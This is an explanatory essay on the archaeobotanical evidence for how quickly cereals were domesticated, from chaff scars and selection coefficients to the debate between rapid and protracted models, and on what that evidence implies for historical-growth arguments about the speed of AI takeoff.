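# Was the Neolithic Transition Gradual, and What Does That Imply for Arguments about AI Takeoff?

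## What does early farming have to do with forecasts about AI?

The Neolithic transition was the shift from foraging to living mainly by farming. It began about 11,700 years ago in southwest Asia and happened separately in other regions, including China and the Americas. It interests some people who forecast AI's effects because the world economy appears to have grown much faster after the transition, and much faster again after the Industrial Revolution. If new ways of producing things have twice sped up growth, AI might do so again, perhaps quickly.

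That argument treats the start of farming as an abrupt change. Many archaeobotanists, who study ancient plant remains, now think that wheat, barley and rice took thousands of years to become crops that depend on people. Whether this matters to the forecast depends on which part of the transition was slow.

### Cultivation, domestication and the dates

People cultivate plants by tending or sowing them. A population of plants or animals becomes domesticated when, over generations, it evolves traits that suit it to human management. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, complain that much of the literature conflates cultivation with domestication, and they think a plant can evolve domestic traits without being cultivated. People can also cultivate a plant that never evolves such traits.

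For cereals, the trait that matters most to archaeologists is whether the ear shatters when ripe. A wild ear of wheat or barley falls apart and scatters its grain, while a non-shattering ear keeps its grain until someone threshes it, so the plant relies on people to sow the next generation. Because wild stands also contain a few non-shattering plants, archaeologists look for when such ears become the majority. The main dates for southwest Asia are as follows.

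- **About 23,000 years ago.** People at Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee, seem to have sown wild cereals on a small scale. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* makes the case, and reports no evidence that the practice continued afterwards. The date comes from the radiocarbon readings in *Composite Sickles and Cereal Harvesting Methods at 23,000-Years-Old Ohalo II, Israel*.
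- **About 12,500 years ago.** Late Natufian foragers could grind wild barley into fine flour, to judge from the trials with their rock-cut mortars in *Experimental Barley Flour Production in 12,500-Year-Old Rock-Cut Mortars in Southwestern Asia*.
- **9700 to 8700 BCE.** Villagers managed cereals that were still wild. At Sharara and el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan, Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, found wild-type barley and emmer wheat, growing in soil that nobody tilled every year.
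- **10,700 to 10,200 years ago.** The first domesticated cereals appear, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Prehistoric plant remains highlight diverse origins of cereal domestication*. In the eastern part of the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the southern Levant round to western Iran, they appear 400 to 1,000 years later.
- **7500 to 6300 BCE.** Non-shattering ears become dominant at sites across the Fertile Crescent, by the dates that Whitlam and colleagues give.

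In China, cereal domestication also took about 2,000 to 3,000 years and ended around 4500 to 4000 BCE, according to *Between domestication and civilization*. *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* reports that farmers in eastern North America had their own set of crops by 3,800 years ago, including sunflower, goosefoot and a native barley.

How long cereal domestication took depends on where one sets its start and end. It took between 2,200 and 3,400 years if measured from the first managed wild cereals to the dominance of non-shattering ears. The barley-flour experimenters give a much shorter span of a thousand years of systematic cultivation, with the full set of domestic traits in place by about 10,500 years ago, a date they say most investigators accept. Part of the gap is the time between the first appearance of domesticated cereals and their becoming the norm.

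The rest is disputed. In the rapid model, people domesticated crops deliberately, quickly and in one core area. In the protracted model, domestication took millennia, happened in many places and was largely unintended. Whitlam and colleagues say the protracted model is widely accepted. Spengler and colleagues agree that opinion has moved that way but still see no consensus on how long the early stages took. The history of the term "predomestication cultivation" gives critics of the protracted model some support. *When half is more than the whole* recalls that Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies, who coined the term, meant a fairly short phase by it and concluded that people could have domesticated einkorn wheat within 20 to 200 years.

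### What Childe meant by a revolution

The phrase "Neolithic Revolution" comes from the Australian archaeologist Vere Gordon Childe (1936), in *Man Makes Himself*. Childe wanted a measure of progress that did not depend on anyone's tastes, and settled on the number of people alive. The model was the Industrial Revolution in Britain. By Childe's figures the country had 4.2 million people in 1570, 6.5 million in 1750 and 16.3 million in 1801. Earlier revolutions ought to show in the same way, as an "upward kink in the population curve". (The kink in Childe's own graph is too steep. The 1801 census counted fewer than 11 million people in Great Britain, and a figure of 16 million looks like Britain with Ireland added.)

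Childe did not use the word "revolution" to mean a sudden change. His 1936 account described people gaining control over their food in gradual, cumulative steps. In *The Urban Revolution*, Childe (1950) defined a revolution as the culmination of a progressive change in economy and society that came with a dramatic rise in population. He allowed that the prehistoric bends in the population curve were perhaps less sharp and less durable than the industrial one.

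Childe did think the population responded quickly, writing that our species began to multiply fast only after the first revolution, "but immediately thereafter". The evidence was thin, and Childe admitted that no vital statistics existed. The best evidence was a count of skeletons. The New Stone Age in Europe has left several hundred times as many as the Old Stone Age, though it lasted less than a hundredth as long. That suggests many more people, but we can't tell from it when growth sped up, because the count lumps some three thousand years together and older bones have had far longer to decay. Childe was also writing before radiocarbon dating, and admitted that dates before 3000 BCE were "just guesses".

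### Growth rates, doubling times and counting people

A growth rate *g* is the fraction by which a quantity increases each year. The doubling time is the number of years the quantity takes to double at that rate. It equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent.

A population of 5 million that grows by 0.05% a year gains 2,500 people in the first year and doubles in about 1,390 years. If the rate rises to 0.1%, the doubling time falls to about 690 years. If the rate stays at 0.05%, the population needs about 365 years to grow from 5 million to 6 million, but only about 20 years to add a million once it has reached 100 million. It adds people faster because it is larger, but its doubling time has not changed, so growth has not sped up in the sense that matters here.

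In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) illustrates the effect of farming with the time humanity needed to expand its productive capacity enough to support another million people at subsistence. This took about a million years in early prehistory and two centuries by 5000 BCE, and it takes ninety minutes today. Some of that decrease would have happened even at a constant growth rate, because a larger economy adds the same capacity sooner. The doubling times that Bostrom quotes from the economist Robin Hanson are a better guide to how growth sped up. They are 224,000 years for foragers, 909 for farmers and 6.3 for industrial society.

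Bostrom's unit, the person at subsistence, also shows how to estimate the output of a world without economic accounts. Total output is population multiplied by output per head, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of population plus that of output per head. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that extra food soon leads to population growth, which pushes living standards back down. If output per head always returns to about the same low level, its long-run growth is near zero, and population and output grow at about the same rate.

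Childe relied on much the same link. The supply of wild game and plants limited the number of foragers, and hunting harder would only lower that limit. Cultivators could raise it by sowing more seed, and each additional child could soon help work the fields. In 1950 Childe put the normal density of foragers in aboriginal America at a tenth of a person per square mile or less. Farmers with Neolithic technology reached 30 or more per square mile on some Pacific islands, but never quite reached 2 in pre-Columbian North America.

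The link between population and output is approximate, and it holds better over centuries than over decades. It fails in modern times, when output per head has risen steadily and economists can measure production directly. Estimates of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, rely on guesses about population for prehistory, so they are not independent evidence about growth in that period.

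### Takeoff and the argument from history

In debates about AI, "takeoff" means the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by calendar time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* explains that he measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence.

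Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If a machine went from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon but didn't affect world output until much later, takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition but could still be slow by Christiano's. Because Christiano's test compares doublings, it can also be applied to the past. AI Impacts did this and found two apparent exceptions to the slow pattern, one of which was the beginning of agriculture.

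The argument from history can then be set down in steps.

1. When people took up farming, the growth rate of world population and output jumped.
2. It jumped again with industry.
3. Such jumps recur when a sufficiently new way of producing things comes along.
4. AI may be such a way, so it may bring another jump.
5. That jump may be abrupt, as the earlier ones were.

According to Bostrom, another change as large as the last two would leave the world economy doubling about every two weeks. But *Superintelligence* puts little weight on this pattern, and Bostrom thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously. Rejecting all five steps would not answer those other reasons.

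The archaeology of crops bears on step 1 and the last clause of step 5, but not on step 2. It affects step 3 indirectly, because that step rests on only two cases, and removing farming would leave a single jump, which is not enough to establish a pattern. Even for step 1, the evidence is indirect. Plant remains show what share of ears shattered at a given site and date, but not how many people there were. Concluding from slow domestication that growth did not jump requires the separate claim that population growth kept pace with the changes in the plants, which may well be false. For step 5, whether a change spread over two or three thousand years counts as abrupt depends on whether one measures in calendar years or in doubling times.

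### Three meanings of "gradual"

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three processes. The best documented is the slow change in the plants, as the share of non-shattering ears rose over many generations. The protracted model is about this process.

Slow adoption by people is a separate matter, which concerns how much of their living people got from farming and how settled they were. *Harvesting cereals at Tappeh Sang-e Chakhmaq and the introduction of farming* dates the transition from mobile foragers to settled farmer-herders in southwest Asia to about 13,000 to 7000 BCE. That is some 6,000 years, compared with 3,400 for the longest estimate above for the cereals. Many communities in that period were neither mobile foragers nor settled farmer-herders. Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling domestication*, object that a strict division into foragers and farmers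 leaves out people who managed wild species or lived from a mixture of sources.

The third sense of "gradual" is slow change in the growth rate of population and output. Only this sense directly contradicts step 1, and it need not follow from the other two. A wild ear can feed a family as well as a domestic one if people harvest it before it shatters. Whitlam and colleagues measured barley at el-Hemmeh from before and after domestication. The average grain was 2.40 by 1.64 millimetres when the ears still shattered and 2.47 by 1.77 millimetres some 1,200 years or more later, when most did not. This is one site and one crop, and grains at nearby Sharara were much smaller. Still, it shows how a plant could become domesticated with little change in grain size. Population growth might have sped up well before domestication, or only long after it, when farming had spread to land where wild cereals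 never grew. Childe, for one, thought that people had come to farming gradually and that their numbers had then risen fast.

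## How long did it take to domesticate cereals, and how is that known?

Most of the dates in the protracted model come from burnt chaff. When an ear of wheat or barley breaks up, each piece keeps a scar where it broke off, and charring can preserve that scar for ten thousand years. Archaeobotanists count how many pieces came from ears that fell apart on their own and how many came from ears that people had to break. Estimating how long domestication took from those counts requires several more steps, and critics have disputed most of them.

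### From burnt chaff to a percentage

An ear of wheat or barley has a central stalk, the rachis, and a row of spikelets, the small husked packets that hold the grain. When a wild ear shatters, the rachis separates cleanly at each joint and leaves a smooth scar. Threshing a non-shattering ear tears the joints and leaves a rough edge. Rice has a similar joint at the base of each spikelet.

An archaeobotanist sorts the scars from one phase of a site into smooth and rough, then calculates the percentage that are rough. Some scars are too damaged to classify. Earlier studies used these to set the margin of error, but Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017), in *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, left them out and calculated the margin from the number of readable scars. If a site yields twenty readable scars and four are rough, the share is 20%, but by their method the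 true figure could lie between about 8% and 42%.

The date usually comes from radiocarbon. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a charred seed from how much is left. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied, so the raw age has to be corrected, or calibrated. For the period of early farming, the calibrated age is roughly a thousand years older than the raw one.

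Each phase of a site therefore gives one percentage and one date. No known site was occupied for the whole process, which Allaby and colleagues put at about 4,000 years, so researchers have to order many sites by date and treat them as samples from one regional population. This is easier to defend for rice than for wheat and barley, because the early rice sites of the Lower Yangtze lie within about 65,000 square kilometres, while the wheat and barley sites of southwest Asia are spread over some 3.5 million.

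### Why people expected it to be quick

Hillman and Davies got their figure of 20 to 200 years by applying simple husbandry methods to living wild cereals, measuring how much each method favoured non-shattering plants, and putting the measurements into a mathematical model.

When a farmer cuts a nearly ripe field with a sickle, ears that shatter easily drop some of their grain, while the few that don't shatter reach the village whole. The next year's seed comes from this harvest, so non-shattering plants make up slightly more of the next crop, even if nobody notices them. Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014), in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, give this as the usual explanation for non-shattering cereals. They contrast it with sticky rice, which some Asian cultures probably selected on purpose.

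Evidence of how fast cereals were domesticated therefore doesn't settle whether people intended it. The rapid and protracted models each link speed to intention, but Hillman and Davies expected a fast change that nobody planned.

### How selection translates into years

The speed at which non-shattering plants take over a crop depends on the selection coefficient, *s*. For every descendant that a shattering plant leaves in next year's crop, a non-shattering plant leaves 1 + *s*, so the ratio of non-shattering to shattering plants grows by a factor of 1 + *s* with each sowing. To go from 1% of the crop to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of generations *n* this takes is given by (1 + *s*)ⁿ = 9,801, so *n* = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + *s*), which is about 9.2/*s* when *s* is small. Wheat and barley are annual plants, so a generation is a year.

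The formula works only for crops that mostly fertilise themselves. The non-shattering variant is recessive, so a plant needs two copies of it for its ears to hold. In a crop that cross-pollinates freely, almost all plants carrying a rare variant have only one copy. Their ears still shatter, so harvesting gives the variant no advantage. Self-fertilisation soon sorts a crop into lines with two copies and lines with none, and harvesting with sickles can then favour the lines with two. Allaby and colleagues assume a self-fertilisation rate of 98%.

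| Selection coefficient *s* | Years from 1 in 100,000 to 1% | Years from 1% to 99% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 9,200 | 4,400 |
| 0.003 | 2,300 | 3,100 | 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 140 | 180 | 90 |

Domestication within 200 years, which Hillman and Davies thought possible, requires an *s* of about 0.05. Finishing within 20 years would require non-shattering plants to leave nearly 60% more descendants than shattering plants every year. Archaeologists can't directly observe the period in the first column of years, because a new mutation starts out extremely rare. A sample of a few hundred scars will usually include none from plants with the mutation until their share is somewhere near 1%.

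### What the remains show

An early count by Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox contradicted the quick estimate. Their paper, *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006), dates the first non-shattering wheat to about 9,500 years ago and reports that shattering wheat was still common in cultivated fields 2,000 years later. According to Bower's *Early farmers took time to tame wheat* (2006), they examined 804 pieces of wheat ear from four ancient villages in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria. The oldest village, first settled about 10,200 years ago, had no domesticated wheat. One from 9,250 years ago had a little, and two later ones, from 7,500 and 6,500 years ago, had progressively more.

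These dates look like uncalibrated radiocarbon ages. Calibration would change 9,500 years ago to about 10,700, which agrees with the earliest date the Copenhagen researchers give for domesticated cereals. Four villages are a small sample, though, and a village with a lot of wild wheat might have been unusual for its time.

*Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014) compares 15 kinds of crop from several continents. Non-shattering took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years to become established in the Old World cereals the researchers could follow through time. Larson and colleagues, also in 2014, give 2,000 to 4,000 years for wheat, barley and rice. The two papers share many authors, so they are hardly independent confirmations.

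The record is much poorer for other cereals. Impressions of chaff in early pottery from Mali show that most pearl millet was non-shattering by 4,000 years ago. Fuller and colleagues infer that the change had been under way for at least 1,000 to 2,000 years by then, but their evidence comes only from its end. Maize was already domesticated in Mexico 8,700 years ago, and nobody has a sequence of finds leading up to it. Fuller and colleagues have wild sorghum from the eastern Sahara up to 5,500 years ago and domesticated sorghum from India after 4,000 years ago, with nothing in between.

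Fuller and colleagues also measured the speed of trait change in haldanes. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Studies of wild plants and animals found an average rate of about 0.03, and the rates for crops were broadly similar. This was a surprise, because people had generally assumed that human selection would make evolution faster than in nature. Non-shattering spread faster than grain size increased, often by a factor of ten or a hundred.

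Their selection coefficients, which run from 0.0007 for non-shattering in emmer wheat to about 0.1 for einkorn and barley, are harder to accept. In the formula above, a coefficient of 0.1 takes a crop from 1% to 99% in under a century. The same paper has the change lasting at least 2,000 years, so 0.1 can't describe the whole process. The 2017 paper, which shares four of its five authors with the 2014 one, reports lower values and notes the contrast.

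### Selection by period

Earlier work had fitted a straight line to all the percentages for a crop, which assumes that selection stayed the same for millennia. Allaby and colleagues thought this implausible, since climate, tools and habits all changed, so they estimated *s* separately for pairs of sites. If an older site has 10% non-shattering remains and a younger one, 500 years later, has 30%, the change requires an *s* of about 0.0027. They did this for many pairs and joined the most plausible ones into chains, each meant to follow one line of cultivation as it passed from place to place.

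To choose which pairs of sites to compare, they worked out how strong selection would have had to be for each possible link and how fast people would have had to carry the crop, then preferred links for which both numbers were low. This avoids assuming unusually rapid change or movement just to connect two sites, but it also biases the estimates towards slow change even before the chaff evidence is considered. The selection coefficients are best read as roughly the weakest selection that would account for the remains.

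| Crop | Share of non-shattering remains | Selection, by Allaby and colleagues' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Rice, Lower Yangtze | Under 15% about 5700 BCE; 46.7% a thousand years later | About 0.001 before 5500 BCE; peak of about 0.0033 near 4750 BCE |
| Barley | Almost none before 9500 BCE; up to 30% at a few sites by 9000 to 8500 BCE; 100% at some sites after 7400 BCE | Below 0.002 around 9000 BCE; above 0.003 by about 8000 BCE, and above 0.005 in the northern Levant |
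| Emmer wheat | About 26% at the earlier sites, up to 8300 BCE, all in the southern Levant | Near 0.001 at 8000 BCE; perhaps above 0.004 after 7000 BCE |
| Einkorn wheat | About 22% at Tell Qaramel, possibly before 10,000 BCE; none at two later sites | About 0.001 until 8250 BCE; about 0.003 after 8000 BCE |

In rice, the rise in non-shattering plants from 15% to 46.7% in a thousand years multiplies their ratio to shattering plants by about five. The natural logarithm of five, divided by a thousand, is 0.0016, which is between the early value of 0.001 and the peak, as expected.

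The recorded change in the ears of wheat and barley spans about 3,000 years. Allaby and colleagues conclude that selection on einkorn, emmer and barley was strongest between 8500 and 7500 BCE, but their emmer estimates don't fit that window well, since the strongest selection seems to come after 7000 BCE. The barley estimates are the most reliable because they use more and larger samples, while emmer has only 672 identifiable pieces and einkorn 504. Even the barley data show no rise in selection over time in the southern Levant.

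The einkorn sequence exposes a weakness in joining sites together. Tell Qaramel, in northern Syria, has a surprisingly high share of non-shattering ears for its age, though its dates could be a thousand years out. Jerf el Ahmar and Dja'de are later and have none. Allaby and colleagues handle this by inferring that those two sites were off the main path to domestication. They may be right, but a method that can set aside the sites that don't fit will have trouble finding out that it is wrong. (They also allowed for periods when selection ran backwards, which would explain some falls in the rice series.)

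They then extrapolated back to the time when only one in 100,000 copies of the gene was non-shattering. The estimated date is about 13,000 years ago for rice. For barley it is around 10,500 BCE in the northern Levant and around 20,000 BCE in the southern Levant, and one estimate for einkorn is about 30,000 BCE.

These dates are unreliable. At *s* = 0.001, starting from one copy in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000 would make the date 2,300 years later, and a slightly higher *s* would move it by thousands more. Allaby and colleagues call the cause of such early selection speculative and suggest that people may only have been gathering wild grain. Selection this weak also outweighs chance only in large plant populations, so a few small gardens wouldn't have been enough.

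### Why selection might have been so weak

If experiments show that a crop can be domesticated within 200 years, something must have slowed the actual process, which took ten times as long. Harvesting tools are one possible explanation. Selection in the northern Levant rose steeply around 8000 BCE, at about the time people there began using new kinds of sickle. Before that, they may have harvested in ways that gave non-shattering ears little advantage. Hillman and Davies measured what certain harvesting methods could do, but early cultivators may seldom have used those methods consistently.

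Wild plants probably slowed domestication too. Fields near wild stands would have received some wild pollen, and cultivators whose harvest failed could gather new seed from those stands, which put shattering plants back into the seed supply. Fallow years would also have let shattering plants recover. Fuller and colleagues report that the grain size of einkorn increased at about 0.06 haldanes on Cyprus, where settlers had introduced it, against 0.006 on the mainland. They suggest that the crop's separation from the wild population, or the small number of plants it started from, might explain the difference. A tenfold difference is large, but it concerns only grain size in one crop.

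The last explanation comes from population genetics. Selection requires some plants to leave fewer descendants than others, and a crop can only lose so many plants a year before the harvest fails. Domestication involved dozens of genes, for traits such as seed size and dormancy as well as shattering. If selection was acting on all of them at once, it had to be weak on each. Allaby and colleagues say their estimates roughly match this prediction. The limit doesn't explain why selection then tripled in rice, unless selection had previously been well below it.

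### The case for rapid domestication

Shahal Abbo, Avi Gopher and Zvi Peleg defend the rapid model and argue that the first farmers already knew their plants well when they began sowing them. They have disputed almost every step in the reasoning from chaff remains to the protracted model.

The oldest objection is to the statistics. Heun, Abbo and colleagues (2012), in *A critical review of the protracted domestication model for Near-Eastern founder crops*, argue that the long timetable depends entirely on straight lines fitted to the percentages at different sites. Factors other than selection also affect those percentages, and these factors are unlikely to have been the same at every village for thousands of years. Heun and colleagues also argue that haldanes don't apply to self-fertilising crops, and that self-fertilisation isolates a crop from its wild relatives, which would undercut the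 idea that wild pollen slowed its domestication. Allaby and colleagues later answered part of this criticism by dropping the single straight line and including self-fertilisation in their model, but they still combine data from different sites.

Abbo, Peleg and colleagues (2021), in *Does the proportion of shattering vs. non-shattering cereal remains in archeobotanical assemblages*, focus on the source of the chaff, which comes from settlements, while the protracted model depends on what grew in the fields. A village that grew only domesticated barley but gathered wild barley from the hills in bad years would have a mixture in its hearths. Abbo and colleagues also doubt that farmers across the whole region grew wild and domesticated types mixed together for millennia. The table of years gives some support to that doubt, since such a mixture would last only a couple of centuries with selection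 anywhere near what Hillman and Davies measured.

The objection from 2022 concerns the scars themselves. Emmer wheat has two sets of chromosomes, A and B, each with its own copy of a gene called *Btr1* that makes ears shatter. An ear holds together fully only if both copies are broken. If just one is broken, the upper half shatters and the lower half holds. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher tested this by breeding the domesticated version of one copy or the other into a wild emmer plant. Under an electron microscope, spikelets from the top of the resulting ears had smooth scars, the "wild" type, and those from the bottom had rough scars, the "domesticated" type, so a single plant had produced both.

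They also found half-shattering ears in the wild, recording extensive stands on Mount Gilboa in Israel after a few days of extreme heat in April 2021. In 1974, one researcher reported a single plant with fully non-shattering ears on the same mountain, but the three have looked for others for twenty years without finding any. Such plants should be rare, because they need two separate mutations and can't spread their own seed.

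*When half is more than the whole* concludes from this that the proportion of rough scars can't track selection in wheat, because a site where half the scars are rough might have had a field in which every plant was half-shattering. It also concludes that the proportion would change with the date of harvest. People who reaped early would bring home the whole ear, with both kinds of scar, while those who reaped late would find the top already gone and bring home mostly rough scars.

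The other conclusion is that gatherers could have deliberately picked out half-shattering plants as seed. These plants can survive in the wild for some time, so gatherers would have had a fair chance of seeing them. This answers a difficulty for the rapid model, that people can't choose a plant they never come across.

The argument from legumes doesn't depend on scars. Wild legumes have strongly dormant seeds, and Peleg, Abbo and Gopher cite growing experiments in which cultivation wasn't worthwhile unless the grower had a mutant that germinated freely. If so, people must have found the mutant before they began farming the plant, and a long period of cultivating wild legumes is implausible. *Early agricultural pathways* lists the crops that started farming in southwest Asia as einkorn, emmer, barley, lentil, pea, chickpea, bitter vetch and flax. Since this set includes both cereals and legumes,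 Peleg, Abbo and Gopher see no reason to assume that cereals took longer to domesticate.

### How far the objections reach

The half-shattering ear is a serious problem for the emmer evidence but much less of one for barley. Barley has a single genome, and a mutation in either of two neighbouring genes, *Btr1* or *Btr2*, is enough to stop the ear shattering. Crosses between barley varieties do vary in brittleness, so the scars aren't perfectly clean evidence, but barley has nothing like emmer's half-shattering stage. Barley is also the best-documented cereal in the region, and its non-shattering share rises from almost nothing to 100% over about two thousand years. Einkorn falls somewhere between the two. One mutation is enough to stop its ears shattering, but researchers have found patches of partly brittle plants among wild einkorn in Turkey. Rice has a separate record, which also shows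 a slow change.

Even for emmer, half-shattering plants alone can't easily produce the whole trend. If people reap the ears whole, about half the scars are rough. For that share to rise further, either the second mutation has to spread, which is selection, or people have to reap later and later. Later reaping would require villages hundreds of kilometres apart to shift their harvest dates in the same direction for many centuries. There is also no particular reason to expect a two-stage change to be fast, since the second mutation has to spread as well as the first.

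The complaint about settlements and fields is harder to dismiss. The best evidence against it comes from Tianluoshan, a rice site in the Lower Yangtze, where the share of non-shattering rice rose gradually over 300 to 400 years of occupation. Because the data come from one village, this trend doesn't depend on combining distant places. But it is only one site, and its villagers might have gathered less wild rice over time, which would also have raised the share.

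The legume argument is weaker than it looks. Larson and colleagues accept that crops other than cereals may have changed faster, because people harvested beans, squashes and roots plant by plant and could keep the best. If so, rapid change in legumes is little evidence of rapid change in wheat. They also cite evidence that people cultivated both cereals and legumes that still looked wild, including the seeds of typical field weeds and stores too large for casual gathering. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher are unconvinced by such evidence from Abu Hureyra, an early village in Syria.

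Part of the disagreement is again about when domestication ends. Fuller and colleagues count the whole period in which the key traits were spreading through cultivated populations as domestication. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher treat growth in seed size as a later improvement, which makes the process shorter.

Neither side has changed its position much. *Emerging evidence of plant domestication as a landscape-level process* (2022) describes domestication as a slow change in large populations over wide areas, and even casts doubt on whether it was progressive. Abbo and Gopher responded that this and two related papers put old ideas into new jargon. Fuller, Denham and colleagues defended all three papers and maintained that domestication was protracted.

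If the critics are right that the percentages can't measure selection, Allaby and colleagues' coefficients would have to be discarded, starting with emmer's. The record would still include sites from before 9500 BCE with almost no domesticated barley and sites from after 7400 BCE where all the barley is domesticated. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher accept the non-shattering ear as a way to tell domesticated cereals from wild ones, so they can accept both findings. These findings are compatible with a quick change at some point between those dates, followed by a slow spread.

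Sites with intermediate shares of non-shattering plants make it hard to conclude more than that. With a selection coefficient of 0.05, a field takes only about 90 years to go from 10% non-shattering plants to 90%. Archaeologists sampling two thousand years of villages should therefore find that most sites are nearly all wild or nearly all domesticated. But intermediate shares turn up in all four crops, from 22% in einkorn to 47% in rice. Either selection in the fields was slow, or villagers went on bringing home wild cereals for many centuries after domesticated ones existed. Even while arguing for slow domestication, Tanno and Willcox suspected that some farmers had gone on tending and harvesting wild wheat as the domesticated kind spread.

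Evidence other than scars also suggests that people were slow to reorganise their lives around crops. In northern China, forest clearance began about 5,000 years ago, according to Fuller and colleagues, millennia after domesticated millet had become widespread. In northwestern Peru, people were eating a range of crops by 8,000 years ago, some 2,000 years before the first irrigation ditches there. Hillman and Davies could therefore be right about how fast a single field can change, even if the surrounding region took two thousand years or more to depend on crops.

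## Did the move to farming go in one direction?

Archaeologists who call domestication "non-directional" are claiming more than that it was slow, since a change can take three thousand years and still move steadily one way. They can mean quite different things by the term: that a crop's traits moved back towards the wild form, that people started cultivating a plant and then stopped, or that a community lived from a mixture of tended plants and wild food for thousands of years without any trend towards farming.

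Evidence for one of these does not support the others, and each affects an argument about growth differently. A rice field that regained some wild plants would have fed its village much as before. But if people were content with a mixture of farmed and wild food, the arrival of crops need not have led to a farming population.

### Crops that moved back towards the wild

Allaby and colleagues suspect that the share of non-shattering plants hovered around a partial level for long periods instead of climbing. Fallow years and restocking from wild stands probably slowed domestication, and they could also have reversed some of it. A change of harvesting method could have done the same, since people who beat ripe grain into a basket would have collected mostly the grain that fell easily.

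Restocking alone could keep a crop partly wild. Suppose the selection coefficient *s* is 0.05, as fast domestication requires, and villagers replace a fraction *m* of their seed each year with wild grain, all of which shatters. The non-shattering share then settles at 1 − *m*(1 + *s*)/*s*. If 3% of the seed comes from the wild each year, the share settles at 37% and tends to return there after a run of good or bad years. If 1% does, it settles at 79%. Above about 4.8%, non-shattering plants disappear. A village could therefore have had a half-wild crop for centuries even with strong selection in its fields, though nobody knows what *m* was.

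Allaby and colleagues looked for reversals by checking whether a backward link between two sites fitted the dates and percentages better than a forward one. For Yangtze rice, it sometimes did. The non-shattering share fell in the later phases at Maoshan, perhaps because irrigation had created more habitat for wild and weedy rice. Some sites further north also have low shares, but farmers may have carried rice there before the trait had taken over. The einkorn remains from Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in central Turkey, fit best if selection had lapsed. For barley and emmer, no backward link was as likely as the forward ones.

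The result for barley and emmer is weaker than it sounds, because most of the analysis assumed that domestication went forward, and sites centuries apart can't reveal a reversal that lasted fifty years. If the critics are right that the proportion of rough scars can't track selection, a fall in that proportion isn't good evidence of a reversal either. Reversal is plausible in general, but the best evidence for it comes from one crop in one region.

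### Large grains on wild barley

Many archaeobotanists have treated large grains at early villages as a sign of cultivation. They reasoned that tilling buries seed more deeply and that larger seeds are more likely to come up from deep soil. Whitlam and colleagues tested this at Sharara and el-Hemmeh, which lie 25 kilometres apart in the same valley. Sharara stood on a rocky slope high above the valley floor. El-Hemmeh was on a river terrace, and people lived there in two separate periods.

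The researchers sorted the ear remains, measured 228 barley grains and analysed the carbon in 143 single grains of barley and wheat. The carbon shows how much water a plant had, because a plant short of water closes the pores in its leaves and takes up relatively more carbon-13, the heavier stable form of carbon. Whitlam and colleagues report the result as a discrimination value in parts per thousand, where a higher number means more water.

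| | Sharara | El-Hemmeh, early | El-Hemmeh, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9250–9200 BCE | 9400–8700 BCE | 7500–7000 BCE |
| Barley ears | Shattering | Shattering | Mostly non-shattering |
| Average barley grain (mm) | 1.91 × 1.25 | 2.40 × 1.64 | 2.47 × 1.77 |
| Carbon value for barley | 17.0 | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| Usable weed samples | 2 | 7 | 0 |

All three assemblages contained some grains big enough to count as "domestic-sized" by the usual thresholds, including the two in which the ears were still wild. At el-Hemmeh, larger grains tended to come from plants that had more water, but water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size. Sharara had a similar trend, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

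Water doesn't explain the difference in grain size between the villages. Sharara's barley had more water than the early barley at el-Hemmeh but much smaller grains. Whitlam and colleagues think a local type of wild barley had adapted to dry ground by producing small grains, so inheritance also affected grain size. The late barley at el-Hemmeh also fits poorly with the water explanation, since it clearly had more water than the early barley but its grains were hardly any bigger.

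Still, if a plant can produce bigger grains in a wet year with no change in its genes, it can produce smaller ones in the next dry year. Grain size could therefore rise and fall in a way that the spread of a gene could not. Whitlam and colleagues go further and propose that better growing conditions first made the grains larger, then people took more interest in the plants, then non-shattering ears spread, and only then did selection make large grains hereditary. The samples from their sites can't be used to test the middle of this hypothesis, because none date from the centuries in which the ears changed.

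### Harvesting ground that nobody tilled

Weeds were the other common sign of early cultivation. In a 2021 study, Weide, Hodgson and Leschner surveyed plants in the southern Levant and found that the supposed field weeds also grow among uncultivated wild cereals. Part of the problem was that archaeobotanists had mostly identified the ancient seeds only by genus, and a genus can include both field weeds and grassland plants.

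The group then built a model based on plant traits. Plants with a long flowering season do well in tilled fields because they can regrow after tilling and still set seed that year. According to the University of Oxford's *A new ecological model to analyse agricultural disturbance throughout the Early Neolithic*, the group calibrated the model on wild cereal stands and fields between the northern Negev and the Galilee. They then applied it to plant remains from some of the oldest villages in what are now Palestine and Syria. The cereals there came from untilled grassland, which could have supported settled communities for more than 1,000 years.

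Whitlam and colleagues found the same thing at Sharara and early el-Hemmeh. One of the nine samples looked more like tilled ground, but it overlapped with modern untilled stands and probably mixed plants from several sources. Only two samples came from Sharara, and the late village at el-Hemmeh had none that could show when tillage began.

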